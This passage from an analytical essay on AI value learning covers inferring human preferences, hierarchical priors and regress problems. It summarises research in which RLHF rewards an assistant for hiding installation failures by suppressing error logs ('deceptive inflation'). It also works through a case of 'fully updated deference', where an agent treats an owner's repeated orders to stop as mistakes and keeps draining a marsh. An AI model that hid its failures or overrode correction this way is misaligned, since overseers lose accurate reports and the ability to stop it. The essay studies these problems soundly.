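The formula also shows where designers exclude the reversed explanation of a person, on which she is good at getting what she doesn't want. If β is −1, she takes the better option only 12% of the time. Changing the sign of β and of every reward leaves all the probabilities the same, so designers require β to be positive, which means they assume that people are more likely to choose what is better by their own standards. This assumption is very reasonable, but the agent did not learn it from people.

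### Shoves, orders and untrodden carpets

Jeon and colleagues extend the Boltzmann formula from explicit choices, such as picking from a menu, to almost anything a person does around a robot, by treating the act as an implicit choice. The designer has to specify which options the person had and then match each one with something the robot could do, because the robot can only assign rewards to its own behaviour. They call the second step *grounding*.

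| What the person does | Options the designer assumes she had | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two routes | The two routes | The route itself |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping here or carrying on as planned |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push she could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly to follow the push |
| Gives an order | Every order the robot understands | All the paths that would obey the order |
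| Punishes the robot | Punishing or rewarding it | What she expected it to do, or what it did |
| Leaves a carpet untrodden | Every state the room could have been in | Everything people could have done that leaves the room in that state |

A robot can understand people much better if it considers the options they didn't choose. For example, a robot told not to go into the water could obey by standing still. But a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have told it to, so the robot can infer that she wants it to go somewhere and stay dry. Studies have also found that people reward and punish a robot according to how well it did compared with what they expected, so a robot that treated punishment as a fixed score would misread them.

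The same method can combine signals. If the signals are independent given the reward function, the robot multiplies their likelihoods. It can also learn from a person's choice of signal, such as switching the robot off instead of correcting it. In their experiments, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most useful signal when the robot knew little, and that comparisons were more useful later for refining its estimate.

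But every cell in the middle and right-hand columns of the table is an assumption. The options are particularly easy to get wrong because nobody observes them. Suppose a man takes the bus every morning. If he could have taken a taxi, his choice is evidence that he values money more than comfort. His behaviour would look the same if no taxi would come to his street, but it would not be evidence of that preference. Jeon and colleagues recognise this risk, and also warn that a robot with a wrong model of people could infer a worse reward function than its designer could have written by hand.

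Some designers also fix the list of values in advance. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with labels for the values relevant to a particular setting. Their program then learns what each value means in that setting and how much weight each person gives it. They tested the method on a simulated firefighter and on drivers choosing routes through a network modelled on Shanghai's roads. The program can learn that a driver cares very little about a listed value, but a value missing from the list can only show up by distorting the weights of the others.

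### Adding assumptions about regret

Armstrong proposed adding the missing premises explicitly, since people seem to share many of them already. In his post on regret, *Normative assumptions*, he observes that when irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, almost everyone considers this a bias rather than a value.

One candidate premise is that people's statements of regret are accurate. Suppose the man who smokes at parties and refuses cigarettes at home often says afterwards that he wishes he hadn't smoked, but never says that he wishes he had smoked at home. If his regret is accurate, he doesn't want exactly what he does, and he isn't indifferent to everything. He also doesn't hate everything he does, since he doesn't regret refusing. This premise therefore rules out all three degenerate explanations in the earlier table.

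But regret isn't always accurate. A woman who insures her house for thirty years without a fire may say she wishes she had kept the money, although buying insurance was sensible. Other people express regret because their friends expect it. A designer can add exceptions for hindsight and politeness, but each will be another judgement about when people are mistaken. In a sequel, also called *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong asks why a designer should use only regret and not other things people say.

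His later research agenda aims to build a complete utility function from such material. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”*, the agent would collect *partial preferences*, which are simple judgements that one thing is better than another, each tied to the mental model the person was using at the time. It would then sort them by level, placing "I hate losing at chess" below "I wish I didn't mind losing". Finally, it would combine them from the top level down, revising its procedure after each level.

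The critic who wrote those comments likes this plan better than most but thinks it has too many hand-designed parts. In image recognition, large models with few hand-designed features eventually beat systems that researchers had assembled from human concepts, and the critic suspects the same will happen in value learning. The critic also distrusts the top levels, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if a machine acted on them.

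Using a larger model would not remove the need for assumptions, because data don't determine how to generalise beyond them. A model that has to single out "human values" from everything it could predict about people needs information about which generalisation to prefer, and the critic thinks people will have to work hard to supply it. One reader replied that this might be easy, because the machine could find every generalisation that seems reasonable, construct cases where they give different answers, and ask people about those cases until few generalisations remained. This is a sensible way to save effort, but somebody still has to decide which generalisations seem reasonable. The critic also doubts that people's answers about unfamiliar situations would be reliable, since people contradict themselves and have not thought about such cases for long.

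### Felt reward as evidence about one's own values

People sometimes find out that they were wrong about their own values. For example, a student might think she wants to be a lawyer, then spend a summer in a law firm and discover that she doesn't. This suggests that people treat their values as something to learn about, with their feelings as the evidence. On this view, pleasure or disgust is more like an instrument reading than a value. A person uses it to update her beliefs about what she values, as she updates her other beliefs.

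The view explains why people discount some of their feelings. Suppose a woman tries a strong cheese and feels disgust. Before tasting it, she thought the cheese was equally likely to be good or bad by her own values. She expects disgust 80% of the time if it is bad and 10% of the time if it is good. Her probability that it is bad therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.89.

Then she learns that the smell of decay triggers disgust in people 90% of the time, whatever they value. If this reflex works independently of her values, the probability of disgust becomes 0.98 if the cheese is bad and 0.91 if it is good. Her probability that the cheese is bad is now only 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.91) = 0.52. The reflex has explained her disgust away, so she may decide to try the cheese again.

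This seems a faithful description of how people reason about themselves, and it clearly identifies where their evidence comes from. The unlearned premise is that felt reward tracks a person's values except when something else interferes. To apply it, she needs to know what counts as interference. She treated her reflex as a cause of disgust unrelated to her values, but someone else might say that an aversion to decay *is* one of her values, and the strength of her disgust doesn't settle which view is right.

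This process may also lack a target. Desires change as people gain experience, but that doesn't mean they converge. If the student would have ended up loving the law after a summer at a different firm, it is unclear what she was learning about. A person can live with this doubt because evolution gave her a way of responding to her feelings before she could ask whether it was justified, but a designer who wants a machine to learn from people's feelings has to specify how it should respond to them.

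### When evaluators see only part of what happened

The harm from a wrong stipulation depends on which part is wrong. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites Skalse and Abate for the general point that a wrong model of how people choose can lead to wrong conclusions about what they want. The paper then studies a different mistake, being wrong about what people know when they choose.

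*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* is a standard way of training language models. People compare samples of a system's behaviour, a program fits a reward function to their verdicts, and the developers train the system to score highly on it. If the evaluators follow the Boltzmann model and see everything that happened, then enough comparisons determine the value of every possible course of events, up to a constant that doesn't affect what the system should do. In practice, evaluators often see only a chat window or a log file, and can't observe most of what the system does.

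Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that has to install two pieces of software. The evaluator reads only a log, which shows an error message if the second installation fails, unless the assistant has added an instruction that suppresses errors. If the log doesn't mention the second program, she can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install it. If she usually assumes that it never tried, she will rate a log with no mention of the program above one with an error message, and the training will reward the assistant for hiding its failures.

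They call this *deceptive inflation*, in which the system raises its apparent performance by making people overestimate it more. The opposite fault is *overjustification*, in which the system gives up real value to stop people underestimating it. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting proving how much work he did last week and has no time left to plan the next week. They prove that if the same events always look the same to the evaluators, a system that looks best but isn't must have at least one of these faults when compared with a truly best system that looks worse.

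The obvious remedy is to tell the learning program what the evaluators can see and what they conclude from it. Lang and colleagues tried this on four versions of their installation examples, using a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. Training that accounted for the evaluator's limited view found the best behaviour in three versions, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck, while ordinary training found it in none.

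The remedy fails when the feedback lacks the necessary information. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. The evaluator's ratings therefore show only the average value she places on success across the two cases, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. A reward function can score success with suppressed errors arbitrarily high and still fit her ratings, provided it scores success without suppression correspondingly low. Lang and colleagues call the set of such undetectable differences between reward functions the *ambiguity*, and more feedback of the same kind cannot reduce it.

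They also find that if there is no ambiguity, and a designer who stipulates gets the evaluator's beliefs only slightly wrong, the values the program infers are only slightly wrong too. The size of the error in those values depends on a multiplier, which becomes large when the feedback only just determines the answer.

### A small calculation with a child's ratings

Nobody forms beliefs about every event in a long computer log, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suppose that an evaluator thinks in terms of a few features. In their model, the value of anything to her is the sum, over all its features, of how strongly each one is present multiplied by how much she likes it. Her rating is the same sum, but with the strengths she *believes* are present. A designer who knows what she believes can therefore attribute her rating to the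 features she believed were present. In an earlier experiment, for instance, people watching a video approved of a robot hand that seemed to be grasping a ball but was only in front of it. Their approval was strong evidence that they wanted the robot to grasp the ball.

One of their examples concerns a child called Alice, who rates four stories.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear telling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
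|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Doubling story 2 would give two units of non-linear telling and two of moral lessons, with a rating of 2. Story 4 differs from this only in having one more unit of non-linear telling and a rating of 4, so that feature is worth 2 to Alice. Story 2 has a rating of 1, so moral lessons are worth 1 − 2 = −1. Stories 1 and 3 then show that rule-breaking is worth −2 and scariness 1. If the list of features is right, these four numbers can predict how much Alice will like any other story.

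Lang and Forré call a model of someone's beliefs *complete* if any two sets of likes and dislikes that would produce the same ratings also give the same value to everything that could happen. This holds whenever the true feature strengths of every possible outcome are a weighted sum of the strengths that the person perceived in the examples she rated. Alice's four stories meet this condition because they contain enough independent combinations of the four features.

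A model can be complete even if the evaluator makes mistakes. In another example, people rate blocks of computer code, and one block contains a security flaw that they fail to notice. If they have never noticed a flaw in any block, their ratings contain no information about how they feel about flaws, and a reward function that favours flaws fits their ratings perfectly. Adding one block in which they see the flaw solves the problem, even though they still miss it in the other. But the designer has to know which flaw they saw and which they missed.

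The story example shows how much can depend on this knowledge. Suppose Alice perceived only two units of non-linear telling in story 4, because she didn't notice one of the flashbacks. With the same tastes, she would rate the story at 2 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 2. A designer who still believes she perceived three units would calculate that non-linear telling is worth 0 to her, moral lessons 1, rule-breaking −4 and scariness −1. He would conclude Alice enjoys moral lessons and dislikes scary stories, when the opposite is true. His equations have exactly one solution, so he couldn't detect the mistake from her ratings. The multiplier is large here because four ratings are only just enough to determine four values.

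Lang and Forré know that designers won't have an exact list of anyone's features. They show that a designer can infer the right values without knowing the true model by using a broader one that is complete and *covers* it, meaning that the broader model can represent every combination of real values and ratings that the true model can. As a preliminary proposal, they suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI systems.

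They also point out that a model whose only feature is goodness always works but is useless. To specify it, a designer would have to say how much goodness each possible outcome contains, which is what she wanted to learn. A belief model helps only if it is easier to know than the values themselves. That seems true of Alice's stories, since most adults can recognise a scary story without knowing whether Alice likes scary stories. It is less clearly true of features like fairness or dignity, which people can't identify without making a moral judgement.

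### When the agent has nothing left to learn

Uncertainty was supposed to protect people from a wrong stipulation, because an uncertain agent lets them correct it. Russell notes that if no further evidence can resolve an agent's uncertainty about its objective, the uncertainty makes no practical difference. The agent can average over the possible objectives and pursue the average as if it were certain. He contrasts this with assistance games, in which people keep providing evidence. But even there, the agent may come to expect that nothing people do will change its plans.

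In the marsh example, waiting for the owner was worth 8 and draining at once was worth 4. The difference shrinks as the agent learns. If p is its probability that draining is good, and p is at least two-thirds, then waiting is worth 20 × (1 − p) more than draining at once. At a probability of 0.99, the difference is 0.2. If the delay reduces the value of waiting by 0.5, the agent will stop consulting the owner once p passes 0.975. If she makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, the agent will stop consulting her once p passes a value just under 0.95, even if the delay does not reduce the value of waiting.

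Critics call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. Once an agent has learned everything its rule allows it to learn, it has no further reason to accept correction. This is harmful only if the rule is wrong, in which case the agent has no reason to accept correction when people most need it to.

A counterexample shows how this can happen even though the agent stays uncertain and reasons without error. Suppose the owner cares about the birds in the marsh, so the true score for draining it is −20. The designer forgot about birds, and the agent's pool contains only two utility functions, which the agent considers equally likely. One scores draining at 5 and the other at 10, and both score leaving the marsh alone at 0. The agent interprets the owner's orders using the Boltzmann formula with β = 1.

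She orders it to stop. Under the first function, the probability of this order is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁵), or about 0.7%. Under the second, it is about 0.005%. The agent therefore treats the order as an unusual mistake, which someone with the first function would be nearly 150 times more likely to make. Its expected score for draining falls from 7.5 to about 5.03, and it keeps draining. If she repeats the order a hundred times, the expected score approaches 5 but never falls below it.

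Defenders of stipulated rules can answer that a rule need only be good enough. People don't need to correct an agent that understands their preferences better than they do, and an agent with a nearly correct rule should end up with nearly correct values. Some evidence supports them. Chan and colleagues' simulations showed that a partly wrong planner can still be useful, and Lang and colleagues' result on small errors in beliefs applies whenever the feedback contains no ambiguity. We also trust surgeons and pilots whose understanding of our wishes is far from perfect.

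But "nearly correct" is hard to measure. The agent in the marsh had a reasonable model of the owner's choices, but its pool lacked one item. Alice's designer was wrong about one flashback. Both mistakes would look minor to someone reading the program, but both reversed the conclusion. A designer who relies on the good-enough defence needs to know which mistakes are harmless before the agent becomes confident, because afterwards it will dismiss her objections as slips.

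The designer could instead program the agent to notice when its own rule is failing. A hundred orders to stop are almost impossible under either function in its pool, and a statistician who saw such data would suspect that the model was wrong, rather than the owner. The agent could do the same if the designer let it doubt the rule. It would then need some idea of what else the orders might mean.

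## Making the agent uncertain about its own interpretation of evidence

A designer can give the agent several interpretation rules, each with its own probability. The agent then has a *hierarchical prior*, a prior over interpretation rules as well as over values, and evidence can change both. If people order the agent to stop a hundred times, it can come to doubt the rule that made those orders look like mistakes, instead of dismissing them all. The designer no longer has to pick the right rule, but still has to include it among the options.

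### Learning values and rules together

The agent starts with a probability P(U, R) for every combination of a utility function U and an interpretation rule R. After an observation e, it updates them all:

P(U, R | e) ∝ P(e | U, R) × P(U, R)

The sign ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so that they add up to one. To find out how strongly e supports a utility function, whichever rule is right, the agent averages over the rules:

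P(e | U) = Σᵣ P(e | U, R) × P(R | U)

This average is the *marginal likelihood*. It does the work that a single interpretation rule did before.

In the earlier example, an adviser calls an act wrong when the agent thought it equally likely to be wrong or permissible. Now suppose the agent is also unsure how reliable the adviser is. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to her being reliable (right 90% of the time), 0.3 to her being uninformative (right 50% of the time), and 0.1 to her being inverted (right 10% of the time). If the act is wrong, the chance that she calls it wrong is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the act is permissible, the chance is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.30. The agent's posterior probability that the act is wrong is therefore 0.70.

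Now suppose the adviser belongs to a school whose training makes all its advisers reliable, all uninformative or all inverted, and that their errors are otherwise independent. A second adviser from the school also calls the act wrong. The chance of two such reports is 0.6 × 0.9² + 0.3 × 0.5² + 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.562 if the act is wrong, and 0.162 if it is permissible, so the posterior rises to 0.78. An agent that used the single rule "each adviser is right 70% of the time" instead of the three rules would have reached 0.84. The hierarchical agent is more cautious because it allows that both advisers may have learned the same mistakes.

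| Reports from the school | Reliable | Uninformative | Inverted | Probability that the act is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| One "wrong" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Two "wrong" | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| Nine "wrong" out of ten | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Very many, 90% "wrong" | 0.86 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

The first report leaves the weights on the three rules unchanged because each rule gave it an overall probability of one half, but later reports change them. If the advisers were tossing coins, they would rarely agree nine times out of ten, so the agent soon abandons the uninformative reading.

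After that, it makes almost no progress. Two explanations fit a 90% majority equally well. Either the act is wrong and the advisers are reliable, or the act is permissible and the advisers are inverted. The agent began with a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for the reliable explanation and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the inverted one. Any series of reports is as probable under one explanation as under the other, so the ratio stays at 6 to 1 and the posterior probability that the act is wrong tends to 6/7, or about 0.86. If the designer had given the two rules equal weight, the agent would have stayed at 0.5 for ever.

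The agent has learned from the reports that the advisers' verdicts depend on whether the act is wrong, but it cannot learn from them whether the advisers tend to condemn wrong acts or approve of them. This ambiguity is a small version of the reversed pair in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, and a prior over rules does not remove it.

The agent could break the tie if it were already confident about some other act. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.99 to torture for fun being wrong, and an adviser from the school says that it is wrong. The chance of hearing this is 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.892 if the school is reliable, but only 0.108 if it is inverted. The odds that the school is reliable rather than inverted rise from 6 to 1 to about 50 to 1, and two more verdicts on acts that seem equally clear would take them above 3,000 to 1. People test advisers in much this way, and Shah and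 colleagues' program did something similar when it learned a planner from tasks with known rewards.

But the figure of 0.99 is a normative assumption that the agent did not get from the advisers. The designer also has to assume that advisers who are right about torture are right about the act in question, but people who agree about clear cases often disagree about hard ones.

### Why more levels amount to one larger prior

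The weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are guesses too, so the designer might add a level that makes the agent unsure of them. Suppose she gives equal probability to two views of how advisers' schools turn out. On the favourable view, the weights for reliable, uninformative and inverted schools are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. On the unfavourable view, they are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The averages are still 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so whatever this school's advisers report, the agent reaches the same conclusions about the act as it would without the extra level.

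The same happens with any finite number of levels. If each rule's probability depends only on the rule above it, the marginal likelihood is

P(e | U) = Σ P(e | U, R₁) × P(R₁ | R₂) × … × P(Rₙ₋₁ | Rₙ) × P(Rₙ)

where the sum runs over every combination of rules from R₁ to Rₙ. For each utility function and each possible body of evidence, the result is a single number. The designer could have put those numbers into the agent directly, as one interpretation rule.

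The statistician Leonard Savage objected to probabilities of probabilities in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Someone unsure whether an event's probability is 0.3 or 0.7 can average the two, and the average is an ordinary probability that determines how she should bet. If she felt unable to state such a probability in the first place, adding a second order of probabilities has not helped her. Savage added that anyone who accepts a second order will find it hard to refuse a third, and so on indefinitely. Applied to the value learner, his objection means that a designer who adds levels is still stipulating a rule, only a larger one.

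I. J. Good, whose ideas about ultraintelligent machines were Dewey's starting point, was also a leading defender of hierarchies in statistics. He defended them on practical grounds, without disputing Savage's arithmetic. People's judgements become vaguer at each higher level, but Good held that the vagueness usually matters less there. In the example, raising the probability of the favourable view from 0.5 to 0.6 changes the weights to 0.64, 0.28 and 0.08, and raises the posterior after one report of "wrong" from 0.70 to 0.72.

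"Usually" matters, though, because after very many reports the same change moves the limit from 6/7 to 8/9. If the designer had been certain of the favourable view, on which no school is inverted, the agent would have become certain that the act was wrong.

Levels also help when there is more than one school. Suppose the first school's verdicts split evenly, so the agent concludes that this school is uninformative. That result was twice as likely on the unfavourable view, so the probability of that view rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The agent's probability that the next school is reliable then falls from 0.60 to 0.53, before it has heard from anyone there. An agent that used the averaged weights and treated the schools as unrelated would have learned nothing about the second school from the first. Savage's point still holds, because a single joint prior over both schools would give the same answer,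 but few people could write down such a prior without thinking in levels.

### What a hierarchy can learn once it has a structure

Children may learn morality by pooling evidence in this way. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) proposes a model of how a child works out how much weight to give different people's interests. Adults rarely explain their general principles to young children. A child mostly sees particular choices and judgements, and rewards and punishments for her own behaviour. From these few, unreliable clues, she has to form views about people she has never met. She can't be born with all the answers, since some societies condemn hiring a relative as corruption while others regard it as a duty.

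In the model, a moral theory is a set of weights on abstract principles, which determine how much of other people's utility someone adds to their own. The child infers these weights from what adults do. If she sees her mother give up an afternoon for a cousin and her uncle lend money to his sister, she can treat both as evidence of how much her family values relatives. She can then predict how they would treat a relative she has never seen. If she only copied their actions, she would have nothing to copy in a new situation.

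Knowing what adults value does not settle what the child will value. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore add two *meta-values*, principles about what kinds of values to hold. Under *external alignment*, she moves her weights towards those of the people she values. Under *internal alignment*, she adjusts her weights to fit her feelings about particular people. If she has learned to care only about her own group and then grows fond of an outsider, she may come to care more about that outsider's whole group. External alignment mostly spreads and averages the values people already hold, so without internal alignment the model can't explain how a society comes to care about people whom hardly anyone valued before.

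This account helps explain how a child could learn so much from so little. But she has the list of principles, the method of combining utilities and the meta-values before she observes anyone. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues explicitly treat one part of this starting point, the capacity and inclination to give other people's welfare some weight, as belonging to a universal human core, not as something the child infers.

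The model is also meant to describe how people's values change, whether or not they improve. External alignment could lead a slave-owner's child to approve of slavery, and internal alignment could later lead the child to reject it. A designer who wanted an agent to learn what is right would have to decide which of these changes to count as learning.

### When an agent may decline free evidence

An agent that doubts its interpretation rule seems to have every reason to gather more evidence. A theorem that Good published in 1967 supports this for evidence that costs nothing. Neth (2023), in *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, states it as follows, with V(f) for the expected value of an act f and V(f | E) for its expected value after learning E:

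Σₑ P(E) × max V(f | E) ≥ max V(f)

The left side is the expected value of learning E first and then choosing the best act, and the right side is the expected value of choosing the best act now. The left side can't be smaller, because someone who learns E but sticks to her original choice whatever E is does exactly as well on average as if she had chosen at once. Picking the best act for each possible E can't do worse than that.

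In Neth's example, two horses are equally likely to win, and a bet on either one wins $1 or loses $2. Betting now has an expected value of −$0.50, so not betting is better. But one horse has a three-quarters chance of winning in the rain, and the other has the same chance in sunshine. Someone who hears an accurate weather forecast first can bet on the likelier winner, with an expected gain of $0.25.

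Neth points out that the theorem tacitly assumes the person is certain that she will respond to the evidence by Bayesian updating, not just that she will. Suppose Ann can make the same kind of bet, winning $1 or losing $2, on the second of two tosses of a fair coin. She does best not to bet, and watching the first toss should make no difference. But she gives a probability of ε to falling for the gambler's fallacy, in which case a head would make her 90% confident that the next toss will be a tail. She would then accept a bet with an expected value of −$0.50. Watching the first toss is therefore worth −ε/2 to her, so she should not watch it.

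The same can happen when the evidence is useful. In another of Neth's cases, the coin has an unknown bias, and a head on the first toss should raise Ann's probability of a second head to two-thirds. A small bet, which wins or loses $1, would then be worth $0.33. A large bet, which wins $2 or loses $10, would be worth −$2. But Ann may overreact, become more than 90% confident of a second head, and take the large bet. (Neth sets her confidence at exactly 90%, but the two bets tie there, so the example needs a slightly higher figure.) If the probability that she overreacts is ε, watching the first toss is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, and she should refuse to watch if ε is above 1/7.

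On Neth's view, Ann is not being irrational. She may never commit the fallacy, but she has seen other people commit it and isn't justified in being certain that she won't. An agent that assigns zero probability to its own failures will continue to do so whatever it learns, as long as it updates correctly. Neth adds that any physical agent, including an artificial one, can malfunction.

Uncertainty about interpretation rules doesn't by itself break the theorem. The agent that consulted the school of advisers had three rules in its prior, but it knew exactly how it would respond to each possible report, so it could not expect to lose by listening. The theorem can fail when the agent suspects that it will misuse what it hears. In the marsh example with a 0.8 probability that draining is good, asking the owner first was worth 8 and draining at once was worth 4. Suppose the agent thinks it has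 a chance ε of misunderstanding her answer and doing the opposite of what she wants. Doing the opposite is worth 0.8 × 0 − 0.2 × 20 = −4, so asking is worth 8 − 12ε, and the agent will stop asking once ε exceeds one-third. A designer who made the agent less sure of its own understanding would therefore make it less willing to listen to the owner. Neth raises the same problem for the argument that uncertain machines will let people switch them off, and concludes that existing ideas for building beneficial AI rely on an implausibly strong conception of rationality.

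Dorst (2016), in *Evidence*, considers a different kind of doubt, about what one's evidence supports. In his example, three engineers study the same complicated data about a plane. Lois is 50% confident that it is safe, Mil 70% and Hiedi 90%. Mil may be responding perfectly to the data and still wonder whether Lois or Hiedi has read it correctly. If she then learns that 70% was the right response, in Dorst's version she should drop to 60%, because she had raised her confidence out of respect for Hiedi, who has turned out to be wrong.

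Once we allow this kind of doubt, it is harder to say why evidence is worth having. Dorst gives the example of someone who glimpses an unnumbered clock whose hand points to one of twelve positions. Suppose her glimpse leaves her thinking that the true position and its two neighbours are equally likely. If the hand is at 2, she should think it is probably at an odd number, because 1 and 3 are both odd, and if it is at 3, she should think it is probably at an even number. Her evidence favours the wrong answer every time, and she knows this in advance, so she would do better to bet on odd or even without looking.

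Dorst regards this description of the clock as a paradox and proposes a principle called *Trust* to exclude it. Trust says that if we suppose the evidence makes a claim at least 80% likely, we should then consider the claim at least 80% likely. The same applies to any other percentage, and after adding any further information. He argues that evidence is valuable in Good's sense exactly when this principle holds. An agent that gathers evidence because it expects to make better decisions therefore already assumes that its way of reading evidence is, on the whole, a guide to the truth.

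### Hierarchies with no top level

Every hierarchy so far has had a highest level, where the designer installed a prior. The philosophers Jeanne Peijnenburg and David Atkinson have shown that an endless series of levels can also produce a definite probability.

Let E₀ be the claim that an act is wrong. Let E₁ be the claim that the rule behind this judgement is sound, E₂ the claim that the rule for judging that rule is sound, and so on. The probability of E₀ is an average over the cases in which E₁ is true and those in which it is false:

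P(E₀) = P(E₀ | E₁) × P(E₁) + P(E₀ | not E₁) × (1 − P(E₁))

Suppose the two conditional probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2. Then P(E₀) = 0.2 + 0.7 × P(E₁). If they are the same at every level, we can replace P(E₁) with 0.2 + 0.7 × P(E₂), then replace P(E₂) in the same way, and continue. After n replacements we have

P(E₀) = 0.2 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + … + 0.7ⁿ⁻¹) + 0.7ⁿ × P(Eₙ)

As n grows, the first part approaches 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 2/3. The last term shrinks by a factor of 0.7 with each level, so the claim at the far end of the series matters less. If E₁₀ were certainly false, the probability of E₀ would be 0.65, and if E₁₀ were certainly true, it would be 0.68. With twenty levels, the difference is less than 0.001, and in an endless series no starting claim affects the probability of E₀.

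This answers an old argument that any probable belief must ultimately rest on something certain. C. I. Lewis claimed that in an endless chain of merely probable reasons, the probability of the conclusion would fall to zero, as the product 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × … does. Hans Reichenbach replied that this calculation ignores the chance that a claim is true even though the reason for it is false. In the example, that chance is 0.2 at every level, which keeps the probability of the conclusion at two-thirds.

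The starting point's influence doesn't always fade. It is the product of the differences between the two conditional probabilities at each level, which was 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 and so on. If these differences approach 1 quickly enough, the product does not approach zero. For example, with differences of 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, it approaches one half. Each claim then depends so heavily on the next that a doubt at the far end still affects the act.

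For a value learner, the harder problem is where the conditional probabilities come from, since they alone determine the answer once the starting point's influence has faded. With 0.9 and 0.5 at every level, the series converges to 0.83, and with 0.6 and 0.2 it converges to 0.33. An interpretation rule supplies this kind of number, such as the probability that an act is wrong given that a certain rule for judging it is sound. Peijnenburg and Atkinson's derivation takes these numbers as given. If the agent were unsure of them, it would need to assign probabilities to their possible values, and those probabilities would need a source too.

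The designer would also have to write the rule that generates these numbers, which here is to use 0.9 and 0.2 at every level. So although the series shows that beliefs can have definite probabilities without resting on a first belief, it still depends on a rule that someone had to choose.

### The same regress for decisions

The agent still has to act on its probabilities, however it arrives at them. In the first marsh example, Dewey's agent averaged over its utility functions and left the marsh alone, although draining it was probably good. Under the principle philosophers call *My Favourite Theory*, the agent would instead act on the most probable utility function and drain the marsh. If the agent is unsure which principle is right, it seems to need another principle to choose between them, and it may be unsure of that one too.

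Philosophers discuss this regress as a problem about acting under moral uncertainty. In *Metanormative Regress*, Tarsney reports that Andrew Sepielli, who has defended principles for such cases, distinguishes doubts we are conscious of when we act from doubts we would admit only if asked. Sepielli would not bet his life on what the strings of a guitar are, but he can play a chord without thinking about it. On a banjo, he has to stop and work it out. Someone could likewise act on a moral principle without consciously doubting it. Sepielli concedes that this explains how people manage to act, but not why acting on the principle isn't reckless. He suggests that a leap of faith is still better at a higher level than at a lower one. This seems unlikely to reassure a designer, since a program that stops at the third level does so because she programmed it to, not because its doubts have faded.

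Brian Weatherson takes the regress as a reason to give up such principles. He thinks an agent should do what the true moral theory requires, whatever it believes and however good its evidence for a rival theory. Suppose that eating factory-farmed meat is permissible and slightly better for the person than any other diet. Weatherson's view then implies that someone with compelling arguments that eating it is seriously wrong ought to eat it anyway. This ends the regress, but an agent that does not know the true theory cannot follow the advice. Risberg (2023), in *Ethics and the Question of What to Do*, remarks that the advice is close to a platitude but does not address the uncertain person's question.

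Philip Trammell argued that the regress can be harmless because the levels may converge. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.8 probability that draining the marsh is worth 10 and a 0.2 probability that it is worth −20. The agent is also unsure how to combine these values, and gives equal weight to two principles at every level. One uses the average score from the level below, while the other is more cautious and uses the midpoint between that average and the lowest score.

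| Level | Score from averaging | Score from caution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −8 |
| 2 | −2 | −5 |
| 3 | −3.5 | −4.25 |
| 4 | −3.875 | −4.0625 |
| Limit | −4 | −4 |

Leaving the marsh alone is worth 0. At the first level, the two principles disagree about whether to drain it. From the second level on, both favour leaving it alone, and their scores for draining it approach −4. The agent can therefore choose to leave it alone without being certain which principle is right.

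Tarsney lists the main conditions for this result. At each level, the agent may take only finitely many principles seriously. Every principle must score every option, and all must use the same scale. Each principle must also be *compromising*, meaning it scores an option strictly between the highest and lowest scores from the level below, unless those are equal. Even then, the scores may not meet until the agent has gone beyond all the finite levels. To guarantee convergence along the ordinary sequence of levels, Trammell also had to assume that the same principle is correct at every level and that small changes in the scores below never cause large changes above.

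The need for compromise is the most troubling of these conditions. Suppose the agent gives 99% of the weight at every level to averaging and 1% to a principle that scores every option by its worst case. At the first level, averaging gives draining a score of 4, but the worst-case score stays at −20 throughout and lowers the average a little further at each level. By the twentieth level, even averaging favours leaving the marsh alone, and in the limit both scores are −20. A principle the agent considers very improbable therefore determines the decision. If the agent also gives a little weight to scoring options by their best case, the scores never converge. Trammell acknowledges both problems.

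Tarsney objects that many principles and theories people take seriously fail the conditions. My Favourite Theory is not compromising, because it adopts one theory's verdict and ignores the rest. Many moral theories forbid or permit acts without giving them scores. He also thinks a reasoner with unlimited powers should give some probability to infinitely many principles. So he draws a different conclusion from the regress. Suppose a principle can apply only to people who accept it or accept some higher principle that takes account of their doubts. Then someone who reasonably has a little doubt at every level would never reach a principle that applied to her, and nothing she could do would be rational. Tarsney finds this unacceptable, so he infers that at least one principle applies to everyone, whatever they believe about it.

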